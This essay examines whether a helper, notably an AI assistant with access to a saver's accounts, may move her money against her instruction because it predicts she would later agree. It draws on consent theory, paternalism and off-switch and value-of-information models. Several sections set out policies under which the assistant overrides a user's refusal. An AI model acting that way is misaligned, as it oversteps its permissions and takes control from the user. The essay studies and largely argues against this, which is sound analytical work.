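# Helping Now or Waiting for Consent: Acting on What a Person Would Later Agree To

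## What is the choice between helping now and waiting for consent?

People often help someone who has not asked for help, or who has refused it, because they expect that person to agree later. Parents do this with children, doctors with some patients, and governments with compulsory pensions. The helper is whoever decides whether to give such help, and may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The helper can act now, wait until the person agrees, or decide not to help. Philosophers have argued about this choice mainly as a problem of consent and paternalism. It has also become a practical problem for people who design AI systems, now that these systems handle money, files and messages for users.

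Suppose a saver called Ana has told her AI assistant to leave £10,000 in an account that pays no interest. The assistant has access to her accounts and could move the money to one that pays 4%. It expects that Ana would agree to the move in a year, after reading about how inflation reduces what idle money can buy. Each year of waiting costs her about £400 in interest. If she dislikes the new account, she can move the money back.

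The example is ordinary. In *The Mills Review*, a report for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, Mills (2026) estimates that £300 billion of UK savings is in low-interest accounts, and expects that consumers may eventually let AI agents move their savings for them. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the review, 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations, 30% said so of an AI that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% of one that acts alone on instructions or goals set in advance. Ana's assistant is considering going further than any of these, because it would be acting against an instruction.

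### Benefit, want, endorsement, consent

In ordinary talk about "what Ana wants", people conflate four things. An extra £400 a year benefits her, at least financially. Her current want, meaning what she wants or says now about the help, is for the money to stay where it is. Her eventual endorsement, if it comes, will be her later judgement that moving the money was right, or would have been. Her consent would be permission to move the money, which she has not given.

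Small changes to the story show that these can differ. If Ana refuses interest on religious grounds, the transfer would still make her richer, but she would not endorse it next year or in ten years, however well she understands inflation. If she would love to earn 4% but has told the assistant never to touch her accounts because she likes to manage them herself, the transfer would give her what she wants without her consent.

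*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a similar list for AI. A system could follow a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or moral values. These options can lead to different actions in Ana's case. Her instruction is to leave the money. Her behaviour seems to reveal the same preference, but Gabriel warns that people reveal preferences for things that harm them, sometimes because they do not know the effects. Her informed preference may well be to move it. An informed preference is close to eventual endorsement, but it is what Ana would want under ideal conditions, whereas endorsement depends on whether she will actually agree, possibly while still confused about inflation.

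Consent is not one of Gabriel's six candidates for what an assistant should aim at. That makes sense, because consent bears on whether the assistant may go ahead, and it can have the right aim without having permission.

Some developers already treat these as separate matters. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, lists a user's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing separately. To illustrate autonomy, it says that if a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. If Ana's assistant followed this example, it would tell her about the 4% account and leave her money alone.

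### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. A dinner guest would be trespassing without the owner's permission to enter the house. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power "moral magic" in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996). In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book on consent in criminal law, she added the example of football, which would be a series of batteries without consent.

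Dempsey, another legal philosopher, describes the change more exactly. Valid consent permits the other party to set aside certain reasons against the act, and when that party acts on the permission, the act no longer wrongs the person who consented. It may still be a bad idea or wrong somebody else. If Ana held the £10,000 jointly with her sister, the act could still wrong her sister even if Ana consented.

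According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person also consents only to someone else doing a particular thing to them, under a particular description. A man who agrees to let a doctor touch him for a cancer examination has agreed only to that. So if Ana agrees to the 4% savings account, she has not agreed to a share fund that the assistant expects to return 6%. For consent to be valid, medical ethics also requires that the person have the relevant information, decide voluntarily and be capable of deciding.

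Consenting to something is different from wanting it or being glad of it afterwards. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) illustrates both differences with cases. I can consent to eat at your favourite restaurant while wanting to eat at mine, and I can want sunshine even though it makes no sense to ask whether I consented to it. In a case from the philosopher Donald VanDeVeer, a gang knocks a traveller unconscious, she misses her flight, and the plane explodes with everyone on board. She is glad she missed it, but she can still think that the gang wronged her and demand compensation. Similarly, suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has crawled inside. The owner can be glad of it afterwards and still think that the prankster wronged them.

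According to Chwang, a person consents to something when she doesn't mind it, in the practical sense that she gives up her right to complain or seek compensation. To apply this test to Ana, suppose the assistant moves the money today, and in a year she finds an extra £400. She might say that she is pleased and doesn't mind that the assistant went ahead. Or she might say that she is pleased about the money but is cutting off the assistant's access to her accounts. She is glad in both cases, but she has consented after the fact only in the first.

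### Paternalism, soft and hard

If the assistant moves the money today for Ana's sake, it acts paternalistically. Paternalism is interfering with a person, against or without her will, for her own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for it: the act interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, the helper acts without her consent, and the helper acts only because it believes the act will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. All three hold for Ana, though the third would fail if the assistant chose the 4% account partly because its maker earned a commission on it. The definition doesn't require a refusal, so a transfer behind Ana's back would count even if she had never mentioned the account.

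Philosophers disagree about when paternalism is justified, and the usual illustration is John Stuart Mill's damaged bridge. A man is about to step onto the bridge, and nobody present speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes the soft view as holding that interference can be justified only where the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way.

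Ana's case fits soft paternalism less well than the case of the man at the bridge, although she has not read about inflation and her instruction may rest on ignorance. The man is seconds from falling and cannot understand a warning, but the assistant could tell Ana in a two-line message what the idle account costs her. Waiting a day for her reply would cost a little over £1 in interest. If she reads the message and still says no, only a hard paternalist has grounds for moving the money. The case becomes difficult if the assistant still expects her to agree in a year, once she has absorbed the facts.

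Even a plainly uninformed refusal carries more weight than the soft view suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding, when there is no time to correct him. Some philosophers would permit the operation. Medical practice forbids strapping him to the bed, and that seems right. A refusal can bind other people even when it lacks the understanding that consent needs to be valid.

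Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with someone's means from interfering with her ends. If Ana wants her savings to hold their value, an account that pays no interest is a poor means to that end, and the transfer would correct it. If she thinks interest is wrong, the transfer would override her end. The assistant sees the same instruction in both cases, so it would have to know her reasons to tell which kind of interference the transfer was.

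### Consent before, during, after and never

Writers on consent sort it by when the person gives it.

| Kind of consent | When the person gives it | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Before the act | On Monday she tells the assistant to move the money on Friday |
| Concurrent | During the act | She watches the transfer go through and approves it as it happens |
| Subsequent | After the act | She learns of the transfer a week later and says she does not mind |
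| Hypothetical | Never; she would give it under stated conditions | She would say yes if she had read about inflation, but she has not read about it and has not said yes |

Prior consent can cover a whole class of acts. Ana might give the assistant standing permission to move any money above £2,000 that is earning nothing, without checking with her. Mills expects this kind of consent to become more common in finance, with consumers setting boundaries in advance instead of approving each step.

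Several of these kinds already exist in law. Under regulation 67 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a UK payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can withdraw consent to the series at any time, and future payments then no longer count as authorised. The payer can also consent after a payment has gone through, but only if payer and provider have agreed to this, and Ana's assistant has no such agreement.

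When the assistant could act, it has only a forecast of later consent. In a 1972 article that Chwang quotes, Dworkin described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later recognize that the parents were right. In Ana's case, the assistant would be making a similar wager, and philosophers dispute whether later consent, even when it is given, can justify what the helper has already done.

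Hypothetical consent is a different kind of claim because no later event has to confirm it. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient, who has not agreed to treatment but presumably would if she could. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calls it puzzling because it seems to matter morally in many cases, yet there seem to be principled reasons why it cannot. Part of his answer is that autonomy contains two concerns. Sovereignty is roughly having the final say over one's own affairs, and nonalienation is roughly living a life that fits one's deeper commitments. If Ana cares about keeping her savings whole, the transfer fits her commitments but still takes the final say away from her. Treating the unconscious patient doesn't override her in this way, because she can't make a decision at that moment, whereas Ana can and already has.

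In medicine, "deferred consent" means that doctors treat a patient or enrol her in a study first, usually in an emergency, and ask for consent afterwards. The term can be misread as putting off the treatment or study until the patient agrees.

### What pulls in each direction

The case for acting now is that Ana benefits sooner. A year's delay costs her about £400, and three years' delay costs about £1,250 with compounding. She can reverse the transfer, but she can't recover the interest lost by waiting.

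But if the assistant acts now, Ana loses the value of consent, even if its forecast is perfect. The simplest reason to require consent is that it protects people, who usually know their own affairs best. That reason weakens as prediction improves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent raises the prospect of patients refusing treatments that reliable algorithms predict they will be glad to have had. The entry also gives reasons that apply even when the helper is right. One is trust, since Ana cannot rely on the assistant to follow her instructions if it drops them whenever it foresees a change of mind. Another is non-domination, the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control. Ana would be under such control even if the assistant moved her money only when this was good for her, because the assistant would still decide when to do it.

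The need for full consent procedures grows when an act is risky, intimate or contested, and shrinks when it is routine. A nurse taking blood need not explain every remote risk of a needle prick, but she still may not hold down a patient who refuses. Low stakes are a much better reason to act without asking than to override a refusal, and Ana has refused the savings transfer, which is a low-stakes act.

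Acting now also risks imposing a choice on Ana, because the forecast that she would later agree may be wrong. She may need the cash on Tuesday for a deposit on a flat. She may have a reason she never mentioned, or she may read about inflation and still not care. In any of these cases, the assistant has replaced her judgement with its own, and she will not agree later.

Reversibility reduces this risk, but less than it seems to. Much of the £300 billion sits in poor accounts because people rarely switch, and a person who does not get round to leaving a bad account may not get round to leaving one that an assistant chose for her either. Employers rely on the same inertia when they enrol staff in pension plans automatically, which raises savings rates even though anyone can easily opt out. So if the £10,000 is still earning 4% in a year and Ana has raised no objection, the assistant has learned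 little about whether she agrees, because she may not have noticed the move.

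## What does each policy on timing assume?

In 2019, a reader commenting on an online essay about AI systems that cooperate with people suggested a rule for when to help. If the person or animal would eventually consent to the help, the helper should wait until they do, but if they never would, the helper should act now. The reader didn't judge whether this rule was wise, and also suggested another, that a helper should do what the user expects instead of what the user wants.

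Another reader replied that both rules reflect three values. A helpful act is good because of its outcome, whether or not it meets a desire the person has stated. Getting consent first can add value. And helping sooner is better than helping later, as long as waiting would change neither the outcome nor how well the help matches the person's stated desires.

Someone could arrive at the timing rule from these values. If the assistant waits a year for Ana, it gets her consent, which adds value. If it waits for someone who will never agree, it gains nothing, and both the outcome and the preference for speed favour acting now. This reasoning assumes that consent is a bonus that makes good help better. It fails if consent is what permits the help, because a person who never consents never gives that permission.

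### Five policies for two savers

Ana's assistant could follow at least four other policies, and a second saver makes them easier to compare. Ben also has £10,000 in an account that pays no interest. He would like the extra £400 a year, but he has told the assistant that he doesn't want software to move his money. The assistant correctly predicts that he will never change his mind.

| Policy | Ana, who would agree in a year | Ben, who would never agree |
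|---|---|---|
| Benefit rule: help now whenever it benefits the person | Moves her money today | Moves his money today |
| Consent rule: help only once the person consents | Tells her about the 4% account and waits | Leaves his money alone |
| Forecast rule: help now if the person would consent later, otherwise never | Moves her money today | Leaves his money alone |
| Commenter's rule: help later if the person would consent later, now if they never would | Moves her money in a year | Moves his money today |
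| Request rule: never help unasked | Leaves her money alone unless she asks | Leaves his money alone |

An assistant that follows the benefit rule assumes that consent matters only as evidence of what would benefit the person. A refusal counts as evidence because people often have good reasons for refusing. But once the assistant is confident that the transfer would benefit Ana, her refusal gives it no further reason to hold back, and any delay is a loss. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a benefit, which is easy when both savers would like the £400 and much harder when a saver thinks that interest is sinful.

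Under the consent rule, only actual consent permits the transfer, however good the forecast. The person bears any loss the delay causes. In its strict form, the rule assumes that no loss from delay is large enough to justify going ahead without consent, and few people would accept that if Ana were unconscious and bleeding.

The request rule is stricter than the consent rule because the assistant can't even offer help until Ana brings the subject up. This makes sense if people know what to ask for, or if an offer is itself an intrusion. Ana doesn't know what to ask for, because she hasn't read about inflation. Offers sometimes intrude, as when a stranger volunteers advice about someone's weight or marriage, but a message about a savings rate seems only mildly intrusive.

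The forecast rule assumes that a good enough prediction of consent can stand in for consent. The rule has some appeal, because Ana gets her interest and Ben keeps control of his account. But both savers have told the assistant today to leave their money alone. The assistant overrides Ana and obeys Ben only because of what it expects each of them to think later, so a present refusal has no force by itself under this rule either.

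People who defend different policies may also mean different things by "help". The philosopher Raimo Tuomela holds that one agent helps another by contributing to the other's goal, and that the other must accept the contribution. By that definition, moving Ana's money today would not be help, because she refused it. *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, by Bottazzi and Troquard, drops the condition of acceptance, since a person can be unaware of help or unwilling to receive it. On their view, help is prompted by something the person is trying to do, or seems to be trying to do. If Ana is trying to keep her savings whole, the transfer helps her despite her refusal. If she isn't trying to do anything with the money, the transfer makes her richer, but it is harder to call it help in their sense. Neither definition settles whether the assistant may go ahead. Someone who accepts Tuomela's can still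 ask whether it is right to benefit Ana without her agreement, even if they wouldn't call that help.

### How far ahead the helper has to see

The benefit rule requires the assistant to predict whether the transfer would leave the saver better off. Under the consent rule, the assistant waits for the saver's answer, so it doesn't have to predict whether the saver would agree, but it still has to judge whether the saver understood the offer.

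The forecast rule and the commenter's rule both depend on a prediction about the rest of someone's life, and such predictions are hard to correct from experience. Under the forecast rule, the assistant moves Ana's money because it predicts she will eventually agree. If she still objects a year later, it can say she will agree next year. Unless it named a date in advance, its prediction can't be proved wrong while she is alive. Under the commenter's rule, the assistant moves Ben's money because it predicts he will never agree. Nothing can confirm that before he dies, and if he does change his mind, the assistant will already have overridden him.

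An assistant following the forecast rule will override people like Ben if it overestimates how persuadable they are, while one following the commenter's rule will override people too early if it underestimates this. For example, if the second assistant mistakes Ana for someone who will never agree, it will move her money today, although it should have waited for her under that rule.

### Why the commenter's rule overrides the wrong person

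Under the commenter's rule, Ana, who will come to agree, waits a year and loses £400, while the assistant overrides Ben's firmer refusal at once. This seems backwards, because if either refusal deserves less weight, it is Ana's. She refuses because she doesn't know about inflation, and she will change her mind once she learns.

Under this rule, a small change in a very uncertain forecast can also make the assistant act decades earlier. If the assistant expects Ben to agree in forty years, it should wait forty years to move his money. If it then decides that he will never agree, it should move the money immediately.

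Savers who understood the rule would have a reason to mislead the assistant. Ben could protect his account by hinting that he might agree one day. Under the forecast rule, Ana could protect hers by insisting that she will never change her mind. In either case the assistant would reward people for hiding what they think, which would make its forecasts worse.

The commenter's rule makes more sense for animals, which the commenter mentioned along with users. A cat will never consent to a trip to the vet because it can't, so its owner gains nothing by waiting, and helping now seems right. Under the same rule, Ben should also be helped now, but that is the wrong answer for him because he can consent and has decided not to.

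### Help that expires just before consent

The reader who listed the three values also posed a puzzle. Suppose help is worth the same whenever it arrives before a certain deadline and worth nothing afterward, and the person would consent just after the deadline. Is there any benefit in waiting until the last minute, so that the help comes as close as possible to when the person would have agreed?

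In Ana's case, suppose the other account pays no interest but gives a single £400 bonus to anyone who moves £10,000 into it by 30 November, whether the money arrives in January or on the last day. The assistant is certain that Ana would favour the move only from 1 December.

If the assistant follows the consent rule, Ana loses the whole £400. She also loses it under the commenter's rule, because the assistant waits for her agreement, which comes a day late. Under that rule Ben gets his bonus at once, against his will. Under the forecast rule the assistant collects Ana's bonus in January. By 1 December no useful transfer is left for her to approve in advance, so the assistant can expect her only to judge that it did the right thing or to give permission after the fact.

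Suppose the assistant has decided to act without waiting for Ana's agreement, and is choosing between 1 January and 30 November. In both cases, Ana gets £400 and hasn't consented. If the assistant already knows in January everything it will know in November, it has the same grounds for its forecast on both dates. Waiting then gains nothing and adds a small risk, since a fault in the bank's systems on the last day could cost her the bonus.

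In practice an assistant is rarely this certain. Suppose it looks after a thousand savers in Ana's position and tells each of them about the bonus in January. By 30 November, 100 have said yes, 50 have explained that they need the cash elsewhere, and 850 haven't replied. By waiting, the assistant has got consent for 100 transfers and avoided 50 mistakes. For the 850 who stayed silent, it is in almost the same position as in January. So waiting is worthwhile when consent might come early or when the helper may learn more. Here the savers also lose no money by it, because the bonus doesn't shrink before the deadline. With ordinary interest, they would lose some money each day, and the assistant would have to weigh that against what it might learn.

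Being close to consent may matter in itself, but if consent is permission, it is mostly all or nothing. Someone who lets herself into a house the day before the owner would have invited her is trespassing, just like someone who does it a month before.

Closeness could still matter for two reasons. The first is that by 30 November Ana may have read half a book about inflation and lost most of her objections, so the transfer would clash less with her beliefs. In Enoch's terms, it would alienate her less, although it would still take the final say away from her. But this reason depends on her attitude on the day rather than the date itself. If a single conversation on 1 December were going to change her mind, she would be as opposed on 30 November as she was in January.

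The other reason is how long the wrong lasts. If the assistant wrongs Ana for as long as her money sits in an account she hasn't approved, then acting in January wrongs her for eleven months and acting on 30 November wrongs her for a day. This supports acting late, at least when the help creates a lasting situation, but much less so when the help is over in a moment, such as pulling a tooth.

### Two golems

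Ana can take her money back. The essay that prompted the comments contains two thought experiments about help that nobody can reverse.

The Suffering Golem suffers terribly at every moment but says it wants to keep living. A hedonic utilitarian, who wants as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, has reason to kill it. A preference utilitarian, who wants individuals to get what they themselves want, would let it live. Someone who cares mainly about the golem's autonomy would also let it live, because they think the decision belongs to the golem. They might make an easy death available in case the golem ever wanted one, but would do no more.

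The Confused Golem also hates every moment and would prefer to die, but it can't admit this to itself and sincerely thinks that it loves life. It might realise the truth if it thought about the question for long enough, but not for a long time yet. The preference utilitarian and the defender of autonomy disagree about this case. If someone can have a preference while sincerely denying it, then the golem does prefer death, and the preference utilitarian has reason to kill it. The defender of autonomy would talk to the golem about what it wants, without steering it towards wanting to die, and would not kill it.

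Suppose the Confused Golem would certainly realise one day that it prefers to die. Under the consent rule, the helper waits for that day, and the golem suffers until then. The request rule has the same result if the golem then asks to die. Under the benefit rule, the helper kills the golem now if death really would benefit it.

The forecast rule also leads to killing the golem now, because it would agree later. But once the golem is dead, it can never give the agreement that was supposed to justify killing it, whereas Ana will still be there in a year to say that she doesn't mind or to cut off the assistant's access to her accounts. The helper is left with only hypothetical consent, meaning that the golem would have agreed if left alone. Whether "would consent" means if left alone or if helped matters in milder cases too. Nobody can check the forecast afterwards either, so if the helper had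 misread a golem that truly loved life, the mistake would never come to light. For Chwang, consent means giving up the right to complain, and a golem that doesn't complain because it is dead hasn't given up that right.

A supporter of killing the golem now could reply that its later realisation would only reveal a preference it already has. The present preference would then justify the killing, and the later agreement would only be evidence of that preference. This is a better argument, but it no longer supports the forecast rule, because it would justify killing the golem even if the golem were never going to realise anything. The helper would also have to trust its own reading of a hidden preference over what the golem sincerely says, and it could not undo the killing. It is doubtful that killing the golem even counts as help under Bottazzi and Troquard's definition, because the golem is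 trying to live.

The commenter's rule gives its worst result when someone would never consent. Under the rule, the helper leaves the Confused Golem alone until it realises that it wants to die. But a Suffering Golem that has thought about its situation for centuries and will always want to live would never consent to being killed. If ending its suffering counts as help, then under the same rule the helper should kill it immediately.

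### Those who can never consent

Unlike the golems, dogs can't speak for themselves. People take them to the vet despite their protests and put them down when they are in great pain, and most people think this is acceptable or even good. One explanation is that consent is required only from those who can give it, and that other principles apply to everyone else.

Pepper and Healey argue in *Interspecies Justice* that animals can't give or revoke consent, though some philosophers think they can. The usual reason given for denying it is that animals lack the information that informed consent requires. Pepper and Healey think the main obstacle is that consent involves forming and communicating intentions about rights and duties, concepts that animals don't grasp. Infants don't grasp them either, but most will when they are older.

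Because of that difference, the forecast rule permits vaccinating a baby but not a dog. The baby's parents can expect the adult to approve twenty years later, whereas a dog will never approve in this sense. It is hard to say whether the dog would consent if it understood vaccines, because a dog that understood them, and rights and duties as well, would be a very different animal. An unconscious patient is an easier case, because she had views about her own life before she lost consciousness.

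Read literally, the consent rule would make parents wait years before changing a nappy. Nobody accepts that, so a defender of the rule has to limit it to those who can consent, and then it no longer covers anyone else. The request rule fares slightly better, because a cat that scratches at the door is asking to go out and a baby that cries may be asking for milk, but neither will ever ask for an injection. The benefit rule is the only one under which the dog and the baby both get their injections now. Under the commenter's rule, the dog gets its injection now because it will never consent, but the baby has to wait twenty years because it will one day approve.

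If Pepper and Healey are right, it is sometimes wrong to help an animal now just because the help would benefit it. They argue that an animal has a right to decide a matter when it is competent to do so and has a strong enough interest in controlling that part of its life. Competence depends on the decision, for animals as for people. A patient may be competent to decide about a mild sedative but not about a complicated course of treatment. For example, they think that Esther, a pig who lives in a house, has a significant interest in deciding whether her human companions pet or groom her.

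Pepper and Healey hold that where an animal has such a right, others can't justify overriding its will by appealing to its own good, much as a surgeon can't justify operating on a competent patient who refuses by arguing that the operation would benefit her. In place of consent, they use assent and dissent. An animal assents by wilfully going along with something. If Esther walks away from the brush, her companions should stop, even if the brushing would be good for her skin. A dog that pulls away from a needle presumably isn't competent to decide about vaccination, so its protest doesn't settle the matter in the same way.

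This restores something like the consent rule for animals without requiring a forecast. Esther's companions can try again after lunch and see whether she is willing. Under the benefit rule, they would brush her now if the benefit to her skin outweighed her annoyance. The same is true under the commenter's rule, since she will never consent in the full sense.

The idea that other principles apply when someone can't consent also raises a problem about adults. Ana can understand a savings account, but she may never understand a complicated derivatives trade well enough to give informed consent to it. If the assistant therefore didn't have to ask her, it could act freely on the matters where she is least able to check its work. Unlike a dog, however, Ana can recognise that she doesn't understand the trade and refuse it for that reason. Her refusal would be binding, like that of the patient who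 misunderstood his operation.

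## When is waiting for an answer worth the delay?

Under the benefit rule, Ana's answer matters only as evidence, but that can still be reason enough to ask her first. Whether to wait for it depends on how much it would improve the decision and how much she would lose from the delay.

### The off-switch game

The usual starting point is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models when a machine would let a person switch it off. The model applies to any helper that could ask before acting.

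A robot is considering an act whose value to a person is U, which is positive if the act would be good for her and negative if it would be bad. She knows U, while the robot only has a probability for each value it might take. The robot wants whatever is best for her, and it moves first. It can act at once, which gives her U, switch itself off, which gives her 0, or tell her what it proposes and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and asking her first does not change the value of either outcome.

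Suppose she judges correctly. She allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so she ends up with U or 0, whichever is larger. In symbols, that is max(U, 0). The robot doesn't know U when it asks, so asking is worth the average of this over the possible values, E[max(U, 0)]. If it doesn't ask, it has to make the same choice whatever U turns out to be. Acting is then worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0:

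E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Asking is therefore never worse than not asking, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning shows free information never has negative expected value. The argument works only because her answer depends on U. If the robot were switched off at random, asking would never be better than choosing the better of acting and doing nothing.

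Suppose moving Ana's money is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The 0.7 already reflects her instruction to the assistant to leave the money alone. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If Ana were a perfect judge, asking would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The extra 3 comes from the bad transfers she would stop.

### When the person may be wrong

Ana is not a perfect judge, because she hasn't read about inflation. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the transfer is good or bad for her. She then allows a good transfer with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth

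7(1 − e) − 3e = 7 − 10e

Asking Ana beats acting only when e, the chance that she errs, is below 0.3, the chance that the assistant is wrong if it acts without asking. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, asking is better only if the person errs less often than the helper would. If the assistant were 99% sure, asking would help only if Ana erred less than 1% of the time.

The same threshold determines whether the assistant should accept a refusal. Suppose e is 0.4 and Ana refuses. The chance that the transfer is good and she wrongly refuses it is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the chance that it is bad and she rightly refuses it is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The transfer is still more likely to be good than bad, so an assistant that treats her answer purely as evidence would move the money despite her refusal. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised AI agents, shows that a helper that combines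 the answer with what it already knows makes no more errors on average than one that just follows the answer. But such a helper treats Ana's answer as an opinion it can overrule, so it isn't asking for her permission.

A robot should sometimes ignore the person's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't show the toddler an off switch. They also model human error more realistically than with a fixed e, by assuming that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. In that model, asking is worth more when the robot is less certain about U and less when the person's decisions are closer to random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

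### Adding delay

Ana's error rate should fall as she reads. The off-switch game has no delay and no penalty for acting without consent, so the terms used for them here, d and w, are illustrative additions to the model. The term d is the fraction of the stakes left if the help comes later. Delay shrinks losses as well as gains, because a bad transfer does less harm if it happens later. Asking later is then worth d(7 − 10e).

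| Policy | Ana's error rate (e) | Stakes remaining (d) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | not relevant | 1 | 4 |
| Ask today | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Ask in one year | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Ask in three years | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.25 |

The values of d roughly fit help whose benefits are spread evenly over six years, as interest is. Waiting a year is best here, because Ana's error rate falls from 40% to 10% while the stakes shrink by only a fifth. Waiting two more years isn't worth it, because her error rate falls by only another five points while the stakes shrink by a further 30% of their original size. In general, waiting is worthwhile for as long as the person's answers improve faster than the help loses value. The bonus that expired on 30 November is an extreme case, in which d stays at 1 until the deadline and then drops to 0.

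If the assistant had to choose between acting now and asking today, it would do better by acting. Many people would object that this gives no weight to Ana's missing permission. One response is to subtract a penalty w for acting without consent, which makes acting now worth 4 − w. Acting now is then worse than waiting three years if w is above 0.75, worse than asking today if w is above 1, and worse than never moving the money if w is above 4. Waiting a year is best whatever w is, but only because a year's delay reduces the stakes so little in this example. If a year's delay left only 60% of the stakes, asking then would be worth 3.6, and the assistant should act now if w is below 0.4 and wait if it is higher.

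All this assumes that the transfer is final, which makes a big difference to the ranking. If Ana's money can go back at no cost, the assistant could move it today, ask her in a year and reverse the transfer if she says no. The first year is worth a fifth of 4, or 0.8, and after that she is in the same position as if the assistant had waited, which is worth 4.8. The total is 5.6 − w, so acting first beats waiting a year as long as w is below 0.8. This calculation assumes that Ana will notice and answer, and that having the money in the new account for a year won't change her answer.

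### When questions cost something

Even a quick question takes up someone's time. In Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), an online post about the off-switch game, a household robot asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a couch cushion. It would never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be practically useless.

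Recent models assign a penalty to asking a question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this approach to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), for example, Pathak and Krishna study a simulated robot that has failed at a task and must either choose a repair itself or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question adds 3. The person is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. With these numbers, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. A robot that is right 40% of the time has an expected penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If the penalty for a question is only 1, the threshold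 rises to 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

The six AI models tested didn't behave like this. They asked about as often when a question cost four times as much, and their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. When they did ask, a single answer raised their accuracy to between 70% and 81%, close to the person's own 80%.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an assistant that weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it, instead of relying on the model to do so unprompted. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and it beat them by up to 1.36 utility points when questions took more effort to answer.

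In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also consider what happens when the user can correct the assistant afterwards. Their assistant generates several guesses about what the user means, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if asking is worth more than acting at once. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained specially for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant also scored about six points higher than one that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it asked less when users could correct a wrong answer, while the other methods asked more.

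As in the reversible transfer, acting first is better when a mistake is easy to correct. This seems fine for a misunderstood question about a film. It fits Ana's case less well, because the model includes the burden of reading, answering and getting the wrong help, but not the harm of going against an instruction.

### When each side knows something

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters to the decision, but Ana doesn't. She knows her own plans, and the assistant knows about inflation and the 4% account. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases like this and finds that always asking can be a mistake even when the person is perfectly rational.

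In the paper's main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best policy, worth 1.75, is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but the pair now also gets the +3 and risks only a loss of 1.

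Garber and colleagues show that the best assistant may ask a person less often when she is better informed. In a variant with three system versions, the best assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, the best assistant runs the safer type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Her extra knowledge lets them avoid the one disastrous combination of code and version and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant stops asking about the safer code.

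If one side can tell the other everything it knows, the informed side can then make the decision alone without loss. If the assistant could explain the 4% account fully and Ana understood it, the only downside of letting her decide would be the time it took. However, partial communication can lead the best assistant to ask less often than it would with no communication.

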